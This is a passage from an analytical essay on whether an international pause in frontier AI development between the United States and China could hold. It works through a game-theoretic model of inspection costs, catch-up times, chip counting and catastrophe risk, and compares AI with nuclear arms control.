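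Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret programme, and w the number of months the programme needs to catch up. The chance that inspectors discover nothing in that time is e^(−mw). Cheating brings no gain as long as this chance is no more than 1.5/2.2, or about 68%, which requires m × w to be at least 0.383. Inspection lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from the pause, so m cannot exceed 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months.

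The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspection strict enough to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth, and each government would rather race. If inspection cost half as much, a catch-up time of about 3.4 months would be enough, and the pause would hold through month 31.8, by which time a cheat could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart. If inspection cost twice as much, the catch-up time would have to be 13.8 months, which is longer than the 12 available on the first day, so there would be no agreement.

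The pause thus lasts anywhere from almost the full three years to no time at all as the cost of inspection varies by a factor of four, and nobody knows the real cost. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the pause would end in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. It would end just as early if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six. If the agreement also required both countries to do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors could confirm it, the pause would last until month 25.5. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to control of the technology. His dates show whether each change lengthens or shortens the pause, but they do not forecast how long a treaty would last.

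The example also assumes that governments accept a great deal of risk. At the minimum level of inspection, a secret breakout succeeds 68% of the time. Even the most inspection that either country would pay for gives only a 49% chance of catching a cheat that starts on the first day, so a government that insisted on at least a 50% chance would refuse to sign. Gan counts the money and effort that inspection takes but leaves out the danger that inspectors might learn secrets, which Coe and Vaynman emphasise. Including it would bring the date forward.

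The model may also make China too weak. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. In the main example, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's computing power. Wang's estimate implies that China has about 14%, so a single national programme using all of China's chips would work at about 38% of the American speed. When Gan tried speeds of 27% and 42%, the pause lasted only until month 8.0 and month 2.5, respectively. A single Chinese company would be closer to the main example, because it has to share the country's chips with other developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of strong ones.

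### Whether a lead makes restraint affordable

In the model, a leader that stops alone for 12 months and spends the time on safety research is still level with its rival at the end. The chance of a catastrophe in either country is 80% if both race and 29% if the leader pauses in this way. If both countries stop for those 12 months, the chance is 27%, so the leader gets most of the benefit of a one-year pause without China's agreement. It needs an agreement to pause for longer, because a second year alone would put it behind. A mutual pause of 24 months cuts the chance to 7%, and one of 36 months cuts it to 2.3%.

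These results favour the idea that a lead gives a country time to be cautious, but they rest on two strong assumptions. The first is the AI Futures Project's guess that unrestrained development by the leader has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The second is that whichever country finishes first will somehow make the other's AI safe. Without the second assumption, the 12-month American pause leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99% in a race, because the follower's programme can still go wrong.

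Stopping for the full 12 months would also use up the leader's lead, leaving it no time to respond to a later surprise. It could slow down instead. In the model, a leader that put only about 0.9% of its computing power into stronger models, instead of the usual 50%, would never fall behind. But its margin would shrink almost to nothing, and the two countries would reach the most dangerous levels of capability at nearly the same time.

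### Whether restraint throws the lead away

The leading companies have a commercial interest in the opposite argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. Anthropic, in a paper on two possible outcomes for 2028, urges America "to decide not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up" (the Chinese Communist Party). Gan's model gives this argument some support. In it, even when both countries comply perfectly, the time the leader would have to respond to a breakout falls by more than half in two years, while the visible gap in test scores stays the same.

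But a leader that loses its lead for a time can still win the race. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader never notices. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen models, but then it has nobody to learn from and its own research is slow, so the leader still reaches the final level first, at month 39.6. The breakout would hurt the leader permanently only if the follower could do something decisive with a temporary advantage, such as disabling the leader's data centres. Gan's game assumes that it could. This may be the most important assumption in the argument, and no published test settles it.

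The growth in chips is easier to change. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a LessWrong post, warns that a badly managed slowdown can use up a country's lead and leave the world with more computing power, making progress faster and more dangerous when it resumes. Plan A's cap would not help much with this, because it allows fourfold growth a year, which is the doubling every six months that Gan already assumes. If computing power stopped growing during a pause, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months and the pause would not weaken. One participant in the online discussion of *AI 2040* prefers a version of the plan with much tighter limits on chip supply, and Gan's model supports that preference. Those limits would also cost chipmakers far more.

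It is not clear when a leader should make its offer. A long lead gives it more time to catch cheating, which makes a deal safer. But a country that is far ahead will probably do better in a race, so the follower has less to gain from a deal that ends in the same balance. If the leader expected 55% of the control over the technology after a race, instead of half, Gan's pause would last only until month 10.8, and at 60% only until month 2.9. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to reject American offers on atomic bombs and MIRVs.

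Waiting until the two countries are close also makes limits harder to enforce. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection, which neither country would pay for unless inspection became cheaper. Plan A would deliberately bring the two countries close before its five-year pause, so it depends more than other designs on cheap and reliable inspection.

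### Differences from weapons that make limits harder

Frontier AI is the main product of the companies that build it. The United States gave up a planned laser programme of about $275 million, while Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report puts private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion. Supporters of limits reply that a cap on training would leave existing models on sale, but that would not satisfy investors who are paying for the next models. Astral Codex Ten makes a better argument: if AI is as powerful as these investors hope, even slowed development would make the economy grow much faster than it does today. This will not persuade people who expect AI to be only moderately useful, but they have less reason to fear falling behind.

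AI also has many uses, and a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. Vaynman and Volpe would expect inspection to fail here because it would expose too many unrelated secrets. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and found that many of them discuss this difficulty. In one of them, Mauricio Baker argues that checking AI could become about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrated on chips. Astral Codex Ten says that equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to develop. Vaynman and Volpe's objection holds until somebody has built and tested that equipment.

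Private companies, not governments, develop the technology. Gul counts three leading American companies, which compete with each other as well as with China. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Still, governments can regulate companies, and Washington already controls where the best chips go. A limit that binds every competitor would also put each company at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone. Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

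The hardest difference to answer is that AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops mattering. A country that can already destroy its enemy's cities gains little from being able to do it twice, so nuclear powers could safely stop building at some level. A better AI model, however, helps its owner build the next one. In Gan's model, the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning. A follower may therefore fear that a small disadvantage will become permanent. Hatz describes a related argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when Washington and Moscow were each vulnerable to the other, and that AI has no such balance yet.

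Some researchers think governments could create one. Hatz summarises a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues under which each power would hold back because the other could attack its AI data centres. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A contains a version of this, since each side could destroy the other's computing power if it accepted the loss of its own. Data centres are large and hard to hide, so the threat is plausible. But the threat might also tempt a government to strike first in a crisis, as MIRVs did.

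### Differences that make limits easier

Very few countries can build frontier AI, so an agreement between two governments could cover most of the field, which was not possible with landmines. Scher and colleagues think that a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would last a couple of years before a third country caught up. That is longer than the pause lasts in Gan's main example, so other countries may not be the most urgent problem. But a cap on new training would not remove models that companies have already published. Luong counts more than 100,000 models derived from just one series, Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

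Chips are easier to count than germs or software because a few companies design the best ones, a few factories make them, and thousands of them together use as much electricity as a town. The AI Futures Project estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips from sales records and other evidence. If China hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips, at Wang's ratio it would have about 0.2% of the American total, much less than the 1.7% that supports the follower's research in Gan's main example. Good chip counting would therefore make a secret programme much slower than the one Gan models. A hidden data centre would also lack the cover of Soviet biological weapons plants, which could pass for vaccine plants.

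The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project in its scenario would have less than a 10% chance of success and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader replied on the project's blog that China would gain even if its covert project failed, because the agreement would have slowed America. But China would have slowed nearly all of its own development too, so it would gain only if it valued American delay more than its own progress.

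A stronger objection is that better methods could let someone train a dangerous model on a few chips. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic thought that researchers would probably find such a method and that Plan A did too little to stop them from publishing it. Another participant replied that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of computing power. If that is right, a cap on chips would also slow progress in methods, but a single discovery could still undermine the inspections.

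Finally, the technology may endanger the country that builds it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Leading powers have accepted limits on some weapons tests that could harm their own side through fallout or satellite debris. But by then they no longer needed those tests, and anyone could measure the harm. Hatz notes that governments do not agree about the risks of AI the way they agreed about those of atomic weapons after Hiroshima.

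More danger would not always make an agreement easier. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe to 25% if the leader races ahead unopposed, a pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost at once at his main cost of inspection. At 75%, the leader would be too frightened of a race to restart its own programme after catching China cheating, and China would know it. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the pause then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.
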